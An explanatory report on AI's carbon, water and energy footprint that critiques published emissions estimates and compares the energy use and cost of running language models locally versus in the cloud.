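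The evidence on air pollution is more direct. Data centres can wait years for a grid connection, so some companies build their own gas-fired power plants. In Memphis, xAI installed gas turbines, reportedly without pollution controls, to run the data centre that trained Grok 4. Researchers at the University of Tennessee then found that nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate respiratory disease, had spiked in nearby neighbourhoods. The IEA expects data centres to have 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas power by 2030, mostly in the United States. Memphis isn't typical, because many data centres still use the ordinary grid or stand far from towns, but it shows the risk of on-site gas power.

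Water follows the same pattern. Google's data centres used 10.9 billion gallons in 2025, about as much as 40 golf courses in California's Coachella Valley, by Willison's calculation. But demand peaks on the hottest days, when everyone else needs water too. Kolasi and Damiani cite research which found that the utility serving Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, might be unable to meet total demand on some of those days. Companies can reduce the pressure by using treated water that isn't fit to drink, which provides over 95% of the cooling water at Google's site in Douglas County, Georgia.

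### Does AI cause 1.2% of emissions?

In July 2026 Kolasi and Damiani estimated that AI would cause about 650 million tonnes of CO2 that year, or 1.2% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. Damiani said this was more than five times what others had reported. Kolasi and Damiani call the estimate a first approximation and publish their assumptions, so readers can check each part.

| What the estimate counts | Million tonnes of CO2 in 2026 |
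|---|---|
| Electricity for AI in data centres | 145 |
| Making chips | 76 |
| Running industrial robots | 51 |
| Materials, construction, freight, land and renewable equipment | about 110 |
| Extra energy use that AI causes elsewhere (rebound) | 261 |

The electricity figure is somewhat high but reasonable. Kolasi and Damiani start from S&P Global's estimate of 788 TWh for all data centres and assume that AI uses 40% of it, or 315 TWh. The S&P figure is higher than the IEA's largely because it includes cryptocurrency mining, which Our World in Data puts at 150 to 200 TWh. Kolasi and Damiani defend including it on the grounds that miners are converting their sites to AI. Using the 267 TWh derived from Gartner's forecast instead would lower the emissions estimate from 145 to about 123 million tonnes.

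Including robots is harder to justify. The estimate counts all five million industrial robots in the world because its definition of AI covers any system using symbolic logic or neural networks. Whatever the merits of that definition, a person deciding whether to use a chatbot has no influence over industrial robots.

The rebound is the largest item and the weakest. Kolasi and Damiani assume that each unit of energy AI uses will save ten units elsewhere over five years, through better logistics, for example. They then assume that cheaper and more efficient activity will lead people to do more of it, using 140% of the energy saved. Starting from 709 TWh, the calculation is:

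extra energy = 709 TWh × 10 × (1.4 − 1) ≈ 2,840 TWh over five years, or 568 TWh a year

The result depends almost entirely on the 140% rebound. At 100% the rebound would add nothing, and at 60% AI would save as much energy as it adds here. Kolasi and Damiani note that published estimates of the rebound run from 110% to 800%. But Koomey and Masanet, in *Understanding AI Energy Use*, argue that nobody can know in advance whether AI will raise or lower energy use in the long run. They also attribute the present growth to the rapid spread of a new technology, not to efficiency. The IEA estimates that economic growth from AI could raise global energy demand by 1 to 4% in 2035, while well-documented uses of AI could save about 3%.

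The conversion to emissions also seems to be wrong. The 709 TWh is primary energy, which includes the heat power stations lose when they burn fuel. Kolasi and Damiani multiply the rebound by 460 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour, which is the rate for electricity. Their own data-centre figures, 145 million tonnes for 709 TWh, work out to about 204 grams per kilowatt-hour of primary energy. At that rate, emissions from the rebound fall from 261 to 116 million tonnes, and the total falls to about 0.9% of global emissions.

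Without the robots and the rebound, about 330 million tonnes remain, or 0.6%. That is still more than twice the figure for electricity alone, so Kolasi and Damiani are right that counting only electricity misses a large part of the emissions.

### What one person's choice changes

Companies decide years ahead what to build, using forecasts of demand and profit. The IEA says that data centres now cost too much for companies to fund alone, so the pace of building depends on what investors expect to earn. Users influence those expectations through subscriptions and user numbers, but each person is only one of a billion users.

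One person who stops using a chatbot will almost certainly not affect whether a data centre is built, but there is a very small chance that they will, and that would make a very large difference. Averaged over many people, the effect should be roughly each person's share of demand. The per-person figures are therefore a reasonable guide to the average effect of giving up chatbots.

Forecasts can also lead companies to build for demand that never arrives. In *Hey Grok, What's a Waste of Energy?*, McKibben quotes the energy analyst Amory Lovins on the American coal industry's 1999 claim that information technology would need half the country's electricity by 2020. The claim was badly wrong, but Lovins says it helped get hundreds of unneeded power plants built.

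Giving up ordinary chatbot use saves very little CO2 compared with other personal choices. Masley estimates that a vegan diet saves as much CO2 each year as a million prompts emit, and that skipping a flight to Europe saves as much as ten million emit. At 0.28 grams per prompt, those savings are 280 kilograms and 2.8 tonnes. The moderate chatbot user in the last section caused about 3 kilograms of emissions a year.

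A year of heavy agent use at Hausfather's rate emits about 370 kilograms, more than the vegan diet saves. Masley's point about reading time doesn't apply to such use, because an agent can work for hours while its user drives somewhere.

Joshi boycotts generative AI to avoid adding to the user numbers of an industry that Joshi considers harmful, and doesn't claim that this saves much carbon. Joshi and Masley both think systemic change matters more than lifestyle, so they disagree mainly about whether refusing to use chatbots helps bring it about. Joshi reports finding no climate organisation that scolds people for using ChatGPT, while Masley reports talking to people whose large organisations refused to buy chatbot access because of the environmental impact of prompts.

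Political choices can affect far more electricity than one person's prompts. Kolasi and Damiani cite an estimate that local communities blocked $130 billion worth of data centres in the first three months of 2026. Joshi describes a Virginia community that defeated a 3.5 GW gas power station meant for a data centre. Governments and regulators decide whether data centres or households pay for new power lines, and candidates' positions on the industry have already decided some Virginia elections. People can take part in those decisions whether or not they use a chatbot.

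## Does running a model at home use less energy?

Running a model at home usually doesn't use less energy than running the same model in the cloud. A busy data-centre chip works for many people at once and can produce an answer with a tenth or less of the energy that a home computer needs. But most people who move to a local model also move to a much smaller one, which does so much less calculation that it can still use less energy than a large cloud model. The total also depends on how long the home computer is left on but idle.

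### Why sharing a chip saves energy

To write one token, a chip reads most or all of the model's weights from memory. For a model with 8 billion parameters at two bytes each, that means moving up to 16 gigabytes per token. Moving the data takes longer than doing the arithmetic, so a chip that serves one person spends much of its time waiting for data while still drawing power. *Understanding Efficiency* (Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni, 2026) reports that Nvidia's H100 chip draws about 120 watts even when idle.

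Batching puts that time to use. If 20 people are waiting for their next token, the chip reads the weights once and applies them to all 20 conversations. Modern servers use continuous batching, in which a new request joins the group at the next token and a finished one leaves, so nobody has to wait for a full group to form.

Luo and colleagues measured the power use of a server at different loads. At one request per second, it drew 1,185 watts and generated 401 tokens per second. At 16 requests per second, it drew only 16% more power (1,375 watts) but generated 1,494 tokens per second, so the energy per token fell by more than two-thirds. An agent working alone on the same server used 63 times as much energy per token as the fully loaded server.

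Delavande and colleagues sent 10,000 requests to the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. Handling them one at a time with a standard software library used 0.12 Wh per request. A server program that batches requests used 0.0096 Wh per request, and as little as 0.0011 Wh when the requests arrived at regular half-second intervals. Some of this saving came from better software rather than batching. Even so, the 70-billion-parameter version, batched on four chips, used as little as 0.024 Wh per request, a fifth of what the small version used when handling requests one at a time.

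A person chatting with a model at home sends one request at a time, so no other request shares the chip. Someone with many jobs waiting, such as a folder of documents to summarise, can run several at once. *Toward Sustainability-Aware LLM Inference on Edge Clusters* (2025) reports that carbon emissions per prompt on a Jetson, a small Nvidia computer, fell by about two-thirds when it processed four prompts at a time. With eight at a time, it ran short of memory and made errors.

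### The same model on a Mac and in a data centre

Saad-Falcon and colleagues, at Stanford University and the cloud company Together AI, compared local and data-centre chips using about a million questions. Roughly half were real ChatGPT prompts and most of the rest were reasoning problems. More than 20 models small enough to count as local answered the questions. If a question had a known answer, the model's answer had to match it. For open-ended chat, another language model judged whether the reply was at least as good as one from Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model.

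The study's headline measure is "intelligence per watt", the share of questions a model gets right divided by the chip's average power. A slow chip can do well on this measure and still use a lot of energy, because it runs for longer. Accuracy per joule is more useful here:

accuracy per joule = share of questions answered correctly ÷ average energy per question

The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on Apple's M4 Max, a chip for expensive Macs, and on Nvidia's B200, a data-centre chip.

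| Chip and load | Correct answers per 100,000 joules |
|---|---|
| M4 Max, one question at a time | 3.8 |
| B200, one question at a time | 8.7 |
| B200, 64 questions at a time | 105 |

Across the models tested, the B200, a data-centre chip, gave 1.6 to 2.3 times as many correct answers per joule as the M4 Max when both took one question at a time. The B200 has much faster memory and circuits built for the arithmetic these models use. Processing 64 questions at once raised its correct answers per joule by a further factor of 11 to 20. For Qwen3-8B, the two effects together gave the B200 about 28 times as many correct answers per joule as the M4 Max.

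That comparison may understate the Mac's efficiency. Dividing the model's accuracy by its accuracy per watt implies that the M4 Max drew about 350 watts, more than the B200's 250, which seems too high. *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants* (Leitch, 2026) uses outside measurements of about 140 watts for a Mac with the larger M3 Ultra chip. If the M4 Max also drew 140 watts, it would be roughly as efficient as the B200 on single questions, and the B200 would be about 11 times as efficient as the Mac when processing questions in batches.

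The best local combination of model and chip also delivered 5.3 times as much accuracy per watt in 2025 as in 2023. Better models account for about a threefold gain, and better chips for the rest. But cloud companies can run the better small models too, so this progress alone doesn't close the gap between local and cloud models.

### Where the 64% saving comes from

Saad-Falcon and colleagues' better-known finding seems to favour local models. They simulated two ways of answering 80 million questions in a day. In the first, Qwen3-235B answered everything on data-centre chips, 16 questions at a time. In the second, a program called a router sent the easy questions to one of four small models on an M4 Max and the rest to the large model. When the router chose correctly 80% of the time, the second arrangement used 64% less energy.

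The saving comes from the smaller models, as Saad-Falcon and colleagues say. The Mac is the less efficient machine, but it did far less work per question. A data centre could save more energy by running the same small models. Qwen3-8B used about 550 joules per question on a B200 processing questions in batches, while the study's figures imply about 15,000 joules on the Mac, or 6,000 if it drew 140 watts.

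The size of the saving is also doubtful, because the simulation probably counts too little energy for the Mac. With a perfect router, the Mac answered 80.7% of the questions and energy use fell by 80.4%. Unless the large model used an unusually large amount of energy on the easy questions, each answer on the Mac must have used less than 1% of the energy of a cloud answer. If a cloud answer takes about 0.34 Wh, or 1,200 joules, the Mac would have needed under 12 joules. The smallest model that Zähl and colleagues tested on a home graphics card used 99 joules.

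The study's other well-known figure is that local models can handle 88.7% of questions. This includes every question that at least one of the 20 or so models got right, but a user can't know in advance which model that will be. The best single model, gpt-oss-120b, got 71.3% right, but it needs far more memory than most computers have. Qwen3-8B, which fits on many laptops, got 57.5% right.

The main comparison used only single questions without follow-ups. The power readings cover only the chip, not the rest of the home computer or the rest of the server and the cooling in the data centre, and they can be off by 10 to 15%.

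### What an answer takes on a home computer

Zähl and colleagues ran their benchmark on a mid-range gaming graphics card, the Nvidia RTX 4060 Ti, a setup closer to what most people could run. Their prompts ranged from "What is the capital of France?" to requests for several paragraphs. Each model answered every prompt three times while software recorded the card's power draw twice a second.

For a home user, turning off reasoning for simple questions can save more energy than choosing a smaller model. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters used an average of 821 joules (0.23 Wh) per prompt without reasoning. A newer Qwen model with 4 billion parameters used 879 joules with reasoning off and 3,590 joules (1.0 Wh) with it on. A Qwen model with only 0.8 billion parameters used 2,244 joules with reasoning on, nearly three times as much as the 7-billion-parameter model.

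These figures need two corrections, the first of which lowers them. They include the 12 to 26 watts that the card drew while idle with a model in memory. The card would have drawn much of that anyway if the computer was on for other reasons. Subtracting all of it leaves about 683 joules for the 7-billion-parameter model and 3,070 for the reasoning model.

The second correction raises them, because Zähl and colleagues did not measure the processor, the memory or the losses in the power supply. Suppose that the rest of the computer draws an extra 40 watts while the model writes, and that the power supply wastes a tenth of what it takes from the wall. The 7-billion model ran for about 7 seconds per prompt and the reasoning model for 29, so the totals would be:

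- 7-billion model: (683 + 40 × 7) ÷ 0.9 ≈ 1,070 joules, or 0.30 Wh
- 4-billion model, reasoning: (3,070 + 40 × 29) ÷ 0.9 ≈ 4,700 joules, or 1.3 Wh

A typical short cloud answer takes about 0.34 Wh, including the energy used by the server and the building. The 7-billion-parameter model at home therefore uses about as much energy as a far stronger model in the cloud. The home reasoning model uses less than the 4.7 Wh estimated for a cloud reasoning answer, but it is much smaller than the cloud model, and the benchmark prompts were mostly easy.

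Figures for other devices are both higher and lower than these. Alvarez, Genuardi and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Energy Efficiency of Local LLMs*, put a meter on the charging cable of a MacBook Pro, so their figures cover the whole laptop. They ran the models on its main processor, without the graphics chip. The iPhone figure below comes from Saad-Falcon and colleagues.

| Device and model | Energy per prompt (Wh) | What the figure covers |
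|---|---|---|
| RTX 4060 Ti, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.03 | Graphics card |
| iPhone 16 Pro, 4 billion | 0.10 | Phone's main chip |
| MacBook Pro M2, 8 billion | up to 0.16 | Whole laptop |
| RTX 4060 Ti, 7 billion | 0.23 | Graphics card |
| Raspberry Pi 5, 8 billion | up to 0.34 | Whole computer |
| RTX 4060 Ti, 4 billion with reasoning | 1.0 | Graphics card |

The prompts differed, so the table gives only a rough ranking. The Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a credit card, drew a third as much power as the MacBook but took nearly seven times as long, so it used twice the energy. The iPhone was also slow, at 37 seconds per question, but it drew so little power that it used less than half as much energy as an M4 Max running the same model. The iPhone got fewer questions right, 38% compared with 44.5%.

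Alvarez and colleagues also found that compressing the 8-billion-parameter model to 3.2 billion parameters halved the MacBook's energy use to 0.08 Wh. They work for Multiverse Computing, which makes the compression method, so they had a stake in the result.

### Quantization does not always save energy

A quantized model has less data to move, so it should use less energy. Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested eight models at 16, 8 and 4 bits per number, and going from 16 bits to 4 cut energy use by a factor of 3 to 3.5. Accuracy fell by about 2.5 percentage points with each halving of the bits. On a set of graduate-level questions, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model at 4 bits slightly outscored a 4-billion-parameter one at 16 bits.

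Delavande and colleagues got a very different result on the H100. While writing its answer, the 4-bit model used about as much energy per token as the 32-bit one, and the 8-bit model often used two to three times as much. Their software unpacked the compressed numbers to higher precision before each calculation. This added many small steps, and the chip drew idle power between them.

The difference probably comes from the software and the chips. Saad-Falcon and colleagues used compressed versions published by the models' makers where they existed, and otherwise converted the models with tools that let the chip calculate at low precision. A home user can't easily tell which case applies. *A Measurement Study of LLM Inference Trade-offs Across Edge Continuum Hardware* (2026) likewise concluded that the gains from using 4-bit instead of 5-bit versions depend on the hardware and the task.

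Quantization can also help at home indirectly, by letting a model fit on the graphics card. The same researchers found that, for most models, running on the ordinary processor alone used by far the most energy, several thousand joules per trial. The processor drew less power than a graphics card but took much longer. The models in the benchmark by Zähl and colleagues were already quantized, mostly to 4 or 8 bits, so their figures include any savings from quantization.

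### Idle computers

By the estimates above, someone who asks 20 short questions and 3 reasoning questions a day would use about 10 Wh at home and about 21 Wh in the cloud. Over a year, the difference is about 4 kWh, or 1.6 kilograms of CO2 on the average US grid.

Leaving the model loaded can easily cancel any energy saving. If holding it in memory takes 10 watts more than the card would otherwise draw, eight hours a day adds 80 Wh, eight times the energy used for the answers. Programs such as Ollama can avoid most of this waste by unloading an idle model, though the next answer then takes slightly longer to start.

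Running AI at home uses more energy if the computer stays on only for that purpose, because all of its idle power then counts toward the total. Leitch estimates that a Mac Studio, Apple's compact desktop, idles at about 25 watts, or 600 Wh a day. That would be enough energy for about 1,800 short cloud answers.

Leitch ran very large open-weight models on a Mac Studio with 512 gigabytes of memory and compared them with cloud models at turning written descriptions into diagrams of cause and effect. The Mac took 150 to 260 seconds per answer, which at 140 watts comes to 5.9 to 10.3 Wh. Leitch estimated that the cloud models used 1.6 Wh per answer, so the Mac used 3.7 to 6.4 times as much.

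All of these figures are estimates rather than meter readings. The cloud figure of 1.6 Wh assumes an 800-token answer and a published energy rate, and Leitch gives the cloud and server figures an uncertainty of ±50%. The cloud figure may be too high, since scaling the Microsoft estimate of 0.31 Wh for 300 tokens up to 800 tokens gives about 0.8 Wh, which would roughly double the cloud's advantage.

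Leitch argues that the result reverses when an organisation buys its own server and leaves it idle most of the time. At 30% use, according to Leitch, the Mac uses 19 Wh per question and a server with two H100 chips uses 37 Wh.

The arithmetic behind this is wrong on both sides. The server's formula, as printed, gives 16 Wh, not 37:

(0.3 × 5,600 W + 0.7 × 2,500 W) × 5 s ÷ 3,600 ÷ 0.3 ≈ 16 Wh

The formula averages the server's busy and idle power, but the one for the Mac charges it the full 140 watts even when it is idle. Treating the Mac the same way gives:

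(0.3 × 140 W + 0.7 × 25 W) × 150 s ÷ 3,600 ÷ 0.3 ≈ 8 Wh

After the correction, the Mac is still twice as efficient, the same ratio Leitch found. But that ratio assumes a server that draws 5,600 watts, which is what eight H100 chips draw at full power, not two. The two-chip server that Luo and colleagues metered drew 1,200 to 1,400 watts in total, though it used a different chip. If Leitch's server drew 1,400 watts when busy and half that when idle, it would use about 4 Wh per question, half as much as the Mac.

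Two H100 chips have 160 gigabytes of memory between them, too little for the best of Leitch's local models, which takes up about 250. An eight-chip server could hold it, but would also answer many questions at once, which the formula doesn't account for. So the comparison doesn't show which option is better for an organisation.

For a private person, the alternative is a shared cloud service, so Leitch's first comparison applies. Idle time raises the Mac's energy use per question in that comparison too. If its owner asks 50 questions a day and keeps it on only for that purpose, it uses about 840 Wh a day, or 17 Wh per question. If the Mac would be on anyway, only the extra power counts, and the figure falls to about 4.8 Wh per question.

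### Agents on a laptop

*AgentStop* (Pham, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2026), the one detailed study of agents on a laptop, found low energy use. This is surprising because an agent calls the model many more times than a chat does, so a home computer's inefficiency should matter more. The study tested an agent on 500 software-repair tasks on a MacBook with an M1 Max chip. The agent ran a Qwen model that has 30 billion parameters but uses only about a tenth of them for each token. The average task took 8 minutes and used 2.7 Wh, not counting the laptop's normal processor use. That is less than 3% of a large laptop battery.

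Luo and colleagues' agent used about 830 Wh per task on tasks from the same benchmark. The difference in energy comes mostly from the model and the machine. Their model used all 27 billion of its parameters for every token and wrote about 51,000 tokens per task, compared with 7,400 on the laptop. Their server also drew about 70 times as much power as the laptop's chip.

The laptop's agent also failed 81% of its 500 attempts. Failed attempts used about 3.0 Wh each and successful ones 1.5 Wh, because a stuck agent tends to keep trying. Including the failed attempts, the agent used 14 Wh for each of the 94 tasks it solved. On web questions that require several documents, it answered 62% correctly and used about 0.35 Wh on each failure. A much smaller model, with 1.7 billion parameters, used 0.10 Wh per failure but answered 21% correctly.

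Trying a task locally first may still save energy. Suppose a cloud agent uses 150 Wh per task, a rough estimate for one heavy user, and the user sends it only the 81% of tasks that fail locally. With 2.7 Wh for each local attempt, the average would be 2.7 + 0.81 × 150, or about 124 Wh, a saving of 17%. This only works if the user notices the failures, and checking a faulty code change can take longer than the agent took to write it.

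Pham and colleagues built a small program that stops attempts early if they seem likely to fail, based on how confident the model was in its word choices, how much it wrote and whether it was repeating itself. This cut wasted energy by 15 to 20% and lost fewer than 5% of the successful attempts.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues ran the same model on 245 agent tasks on both an M4 Max and a server with eight H100s. The server completed 2.4 to 3 times as many tasks per joule. The researchers also warn that always-on local agents could raise total energy use even as each answer takes less energy.

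### Buying a computer to run AI

Making a computer also causes emissions, and *CO2-Meter* (2025) points out that studies of local AI often leave them out. Cloud companies spread the emissions from making a chip over millions of requests, while those from making a home computer are spread over only its owner's requests.

Suppose that making a desktop computer with a good graphics card emits 200 kilograms of CO2, a round number chosen for illustration. A year of moderate cloud chatbot use causes about 3 kilograms on the US grid. Even if the new computer used no electricity, replacing that cloud use would take almost 70 years to offset the emissions from making it. Someone who also gives a cloud agent one task a day causes about 24 kilograms a year, so the offset would take more than eight years. If making the computer emitted half as much, these times would still be about 33 and four years.

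A heavy agent user, at about 370 kilograms a year, could in principle make up the difference in months. But the home computer would have to do the same work with very little electricity, and the agents that currently use that little fail most of the harder tasks.

People who already own a suitable computer, or would buy one for games or video editing, avoid most of this impact. Only hardware they wouldn't otherwise have bought counts, such as a larger graphics card or more memory. The energy used by screens and Wi-Fi doesn't count, because a cloud chatbot needs them too.

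Second-hand hardware is another way to avoid the emissions from making new chips, although old chips use more electricity. In *DumpsterCluster* (2026), researchers ran a 70-billion-parameter model on discarded Nvidia V100 chips, which date from 2017. This produced 423 grams of CO2 per million tokens from electricity alone, and 436 grams including a share of the emissions from making the chips. The other systems in the comparison produced between 22 and 153 grams.

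The old chips would be a poor choice for a company that serves millions of people, but they could be a good one for a single person. Twenty answers of 300 tokens a day come to about 2.2 million tokens a year, which at the higher rate would emit slightly under 1 kilogram of CO2. Emissions would be higher at home because one person couldn't keep the chips busy, but buying a new computer to reduce them would make little sense.

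### Solar panels and clean grids

A home computer that uses four times as much energy as the cloud causes lower emissions only if generating its electricity emits less than a quarter as much carbon per kilowatt-hour.

A home computer can use more energy than a data centre and still cause less CO2 if its electricity is cleaner. Sweden's grid emits about one-eleventh as much CO2 per kilowatt-hour as the average American one. In Leitch's scenario, the Mac's 5.9 Wh would cause about 0.2 grams of CO2 in Sweden, while the cloud's 1.6 Wh would cause about 0.6 grams in an average American data centre. If the Mac were in America and the data centre in Sweden, the figures would be 2.3 grams and 0.06 grams. Users rarely know which data centre handles their questions, so they can seldom make this comparison for a particular question.

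Running a model on rooftop solar power can still cause emissions. Spare solar power sent to the grid replaces some electricity from other sources, often gas, so if a household uses that power to run a model instead, a power station has to make up the difference. The solar power is close to carbon-free only when it would otherwise go to waste, for example in a house with no grid connection and a full battery, or on a sunny afternoon when the grid cannot take any more. After dark, a house without a battery runs its model on ordinary grid power.

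Heat also matters a little, because nearly all the electricity a computer uses ends up warming the room. In winter, in a home with plain electric heaters, this replaces heating the household would have used anyway, so the model's net energy use is close to zero. With a heat pump, which delivers several units of heat for each unit of electricity, the benefit is much smaller. In summer, an air conditioner uses extra power to remove the heat.

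Saad-Falcon and colleagues note that running models at home also shifts electricity use to household grids without removing it. A town near a data centre might welcome that, since thousands of laptops spread the load over many neighbourhoods and need no cooling water, though the power stations that supply them still do.

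## What does a local model cost, and how much ability does it give up?

Open-weight models are usually free to download, but running one at home saves money only for people who already own a suitable computer and would otherwise pay for a cloud plan. Someone who buys a laptop for the purpose could need nine years to recover its price by avoiding a $20 monthly subscription. The model will also be roughly a year behind the best cloud models, which matters little for simple questions but a great deal for agents.

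### Free plans, subscriptions and tokens

Many people pay nothing for cloud AI. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Pricing* listed limits on the free plan's messages, file uploads, image generation and memory, and a maximum input of about 12 pages of text. According to Anthropic, free Claude users get the Sonnet and Haiku models but not the coding agent or the more capable Opus and Fable models. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Go, an $8 plan with higher limits, it said it would test advertisements on both the free plan and Go.

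ChatGPT Plus costs $20 a month, according to OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Plus?*, and adds stronger reasoning and research tools. OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* lists plans for heavy users at $100, $200 and $500 a month. Claude Max costs $100 and allows five times as much use as the cheaper Claude Pro, according to Anthropic's *What is the Max plan?*. Claude Pro subscribers have to buy extra credits to use Fable, while Max subscribers can use up to half their weekly allowance on it.

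People can also pay by the token, usually through a separate program that connects to the company's servers. The table combines prices from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* with OpenAI's price list from late September 2026. The last column estimates the monthly cost of 20 short answers and 3 reasoning answers a day, assuming 1,000 input tokens per question, 400 output tokens per short answer and 4,500 per reasoning answer.

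| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | One month of moderate chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.39 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 | $10 | $8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 | $31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $50 | $39 |

Agents cost far more. Hausfather's agents used 3.2 billion tokens in eight weeks. At Fable 5.2's prices, including $0.20 per million cached tokens, that would cost about $2,050, or $1,100 a month. A $100 subscription would be much cheaper if its limits allowed that much use, but Anthropic states those limits as multiples of the Pro plan's limits rather than in tokens.

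Fable 5.2's price for cached text is one-fortieth of its price for fresh text. When Couch and Hausfather estimated the energy that agents use, they assumed one-tenth, based on an older price list. The change is another reason to doubt that prices are a good guide to energy use.

### What fits in a home computer

Memory decides which models a computer can run. The space a model's weights need is roughly:

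memory in gigabytes = billions of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

The computer also needs room for its operating system, other programs and the text of the conversation. A long document or an agent's history can take several more gigabytes.

| Open-weight model | Memory for the weights | Computer memory needed |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 12 GB | 16 GB at a squeeze, 24 GB comfortably |
| Qwen 3.6 27B, at about 5 bits | about 16 GB | 24 GB at a squeeze, 32 GB comfortably |
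| gpt-oss-120b, at 4 bits | about 60 GB | more than 64 GB |

Apple's computers suit local models because the graphics chip can use most of the machine's memory. The cheapest Mac mini, a small desktop, costs $899, and the version with the faster M5 Pro chip costs $1,699 (MacRumors, 2026). The first comes with 16 GB and the second with 24 GB, and buyers can pay for up to 32 GB in the first and 64 GB in the second (RedShark News). The new 14-inch MacBook Pro laptop starts at $1,999 with 16 GB, according to Apple's announcement, quoted in Tsai's *MacBook Pro (M6, 2026)* (2026). A few days earlier, Apple was charging $2,199 for the previous model with 24 GB (iClarified, *MacBook Pro (M5) (14-inch, 24GB RAM, 1TB SSD, Silver)*, 2026). Only the M5 Max laptops, which Apple (2026) sells with up to 128 GB, have room for gpt-oss-120b.

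A model that fits in a computer's memory can still be slow, because the memory's speed limits how fast the model writes. *The LLM Time Machine* tested Qwen 3.6 27B on a 128 GB M5 Max laptop and reports 22 tokens per second. The M5 Max's memory moves up to 614 gigabytes per second, compared with 307 for the M5 Pro and 170 for the new MacBook Pro with 24 or 32 GB. If writing speed falls in proportion, the same model would write about 11 tokens per second on an M5 Pro and 6 on the new MacBook Pro. At 6 tokens per second, a 300-word answer would take more than a minute, and a reasoning answer of 4,500 tokens would take about 12 minutes.

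gpt-oss-20b is much faster because it uses only some of its parameters for each token. It wrote 82 tokens per second on Willison's laptop. For someone with an ordinary computer, a model of this type is often the more practical choice, even if a slower one would give better answers.

Home hardware has become more expensive. Apple raised its prices in June 2026 and blamed a shortage of memory chips caused by the AI boom (ABC News, *Apple increases prices for Macs and iPads*, 2026). The MacBook Air went from $1,099 to $1,299 (Tsai, *Apple Hardware Price Hikes*, 2026), and the cheapest Mac mini now costs $300 more than the $599 version Apple sold in 2024. Meanwhile, Anthropic charges 20% less per token for Fable 5.2 than it did for Fable 5.1.

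### When does a local model pay for itself?

The time it takes to recover the price of a home computer is:

months to break even = hardware price ÷ (monthly cloud spending − monthly electricity)

A comparison of local and cloud costs should count only the hardware a person buys for AI and the cloud payments they stop making. Someone who installs a local model but keeps a ChatGPT subscription saves nothing.

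Electricity for ordinary chat is cheap enough to ignore. The 10 Wh a day estimated earlier for a moderate user at home comes to 0.3 kWh a month, or about 5 cents at 18 cents per kWh. A computer left on all day just for AI that idles at 25 watts, like Leitch's Mac Studio, uses about $3.20 of electricity a month.

| Person | Hardware bought for AI | Cloud spending saved per month | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
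| Occasional chatter with a suitable laptop, on a free plan | $0 | $0 | Never |
| The same person, on ChatGPT Plus | $0 | $20 | Immediately |
| Daily user who buys a 24 GB MacBook Pro | $2,199 | $20 | 9 years |
| Daily user who was buying a 16 GB MacBook Pro anyway and chooses 24 GB | $200 | $20 | 10 months |
| Heavy agent user who buys an M5 Pro Mac mini and cancels a $100 plan | $1,699 | $100 | 18 months |

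Someone who chats with AI only occasionally has little money at stake. Moving from a free plan to a local model costs a few cents a month. Replacing Plus with a local model saves $20 a month, but switching to a free cloud plan would save just as much and probably give them a better model than the one on their laptop.

The daily user's result depends on whether the laptop is an extra purchase. If it is, the nine-year payback period is longer than many people keep a laptop, and it would be 23 years if the laptop replaced an $8 Go plan instead of Plus. Someone willing to use a small local model might also accept a small cloud one, and at Luna's 39 cents a month the laptop would take more than 500 years to pay for itself. Resale value shortens these periods, but not enough to justify buying the laptop for the savings.

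The heavy agent user seems to do best, but the 18-month break-even time is optimistic. It is based on the Mac mini drawing an extra 100 watts for eight hours a day, which costs about $4 a month, and doing the same work as the cloud agent. Its 24 GB of memory would leave too little room for the long contexts that agents build up, so a suitable machine would cost more. Generating text locally would also be slow. Hausfather's agents wrote about 229,000 tokens a day, which would take nearly six hours at 11 tokens per second, not counting the time to read files. If the local model fails at the harder jobs, the user may also need to keep a $20 plan for them, which would extend the break-even time to 22 months.

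A computer that lasts five years pays for itself only if it costs less than 60 times the monthly saving. That limit is about $480 for someone giving up an $8 plan, $1,200 for a $20 plan and $5,700 for a $100 plan. A local model never saves money for people on free plans, and almost never for people who buy a computer to replace a few dollars' worth of tokens.

Running a local model also takes time. Installing a program and a model can take a few minutes, but choosing a model that fits the computer, finding settings that work and replacing the model when a better one comes out take longer. For someone who values an hour at $20, two hours of this work is worth $40, the price of two months of ChatGPT Plus.

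In return, the owner gets a model with no weekly limit, no advertisements and no risk that the company will raise the price or withdraw it. According to Anthropic's page on Fable, Fable 5 was unavailable for a time before the company restored access. Some people will also pay more for privacy.

### How far behind are local models?

The best-known open-weight models are mostly too big to run at home. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks. The gap was 8 points, similar to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

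Open-weight models are further behind on some tasks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months in cybersecurity and about seven months on a test of reasoning about photos of furniture assembly. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months in cybersecurity.

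Measuring the lag in months can make the gap look smaller than it is. In June 2026 the open-weight GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, scored 51 on another combined index, the same as a GPT model released 3.4 months earlier. But Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60, as *How far behind is open-source AI?* points out.

The best open-weight models can now do serious work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, consider GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth in revenue. But earlier large models in the two series had between about 350 billion and a trillion parameters, which would take 180 to 500 GB of memory at four bits per parameter. Most people who use models that large will do so through a cloud company, so their abilities are weak evidence of what a model on a laptop can do.

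In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models small enough to run on a single gaming graphics card were 6 to 12 months behind the best models. The card was Nvidia's RTX 5090, which then cost just under $2,500. Epoch AI warned that the real lag might be somewhat longer because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks.

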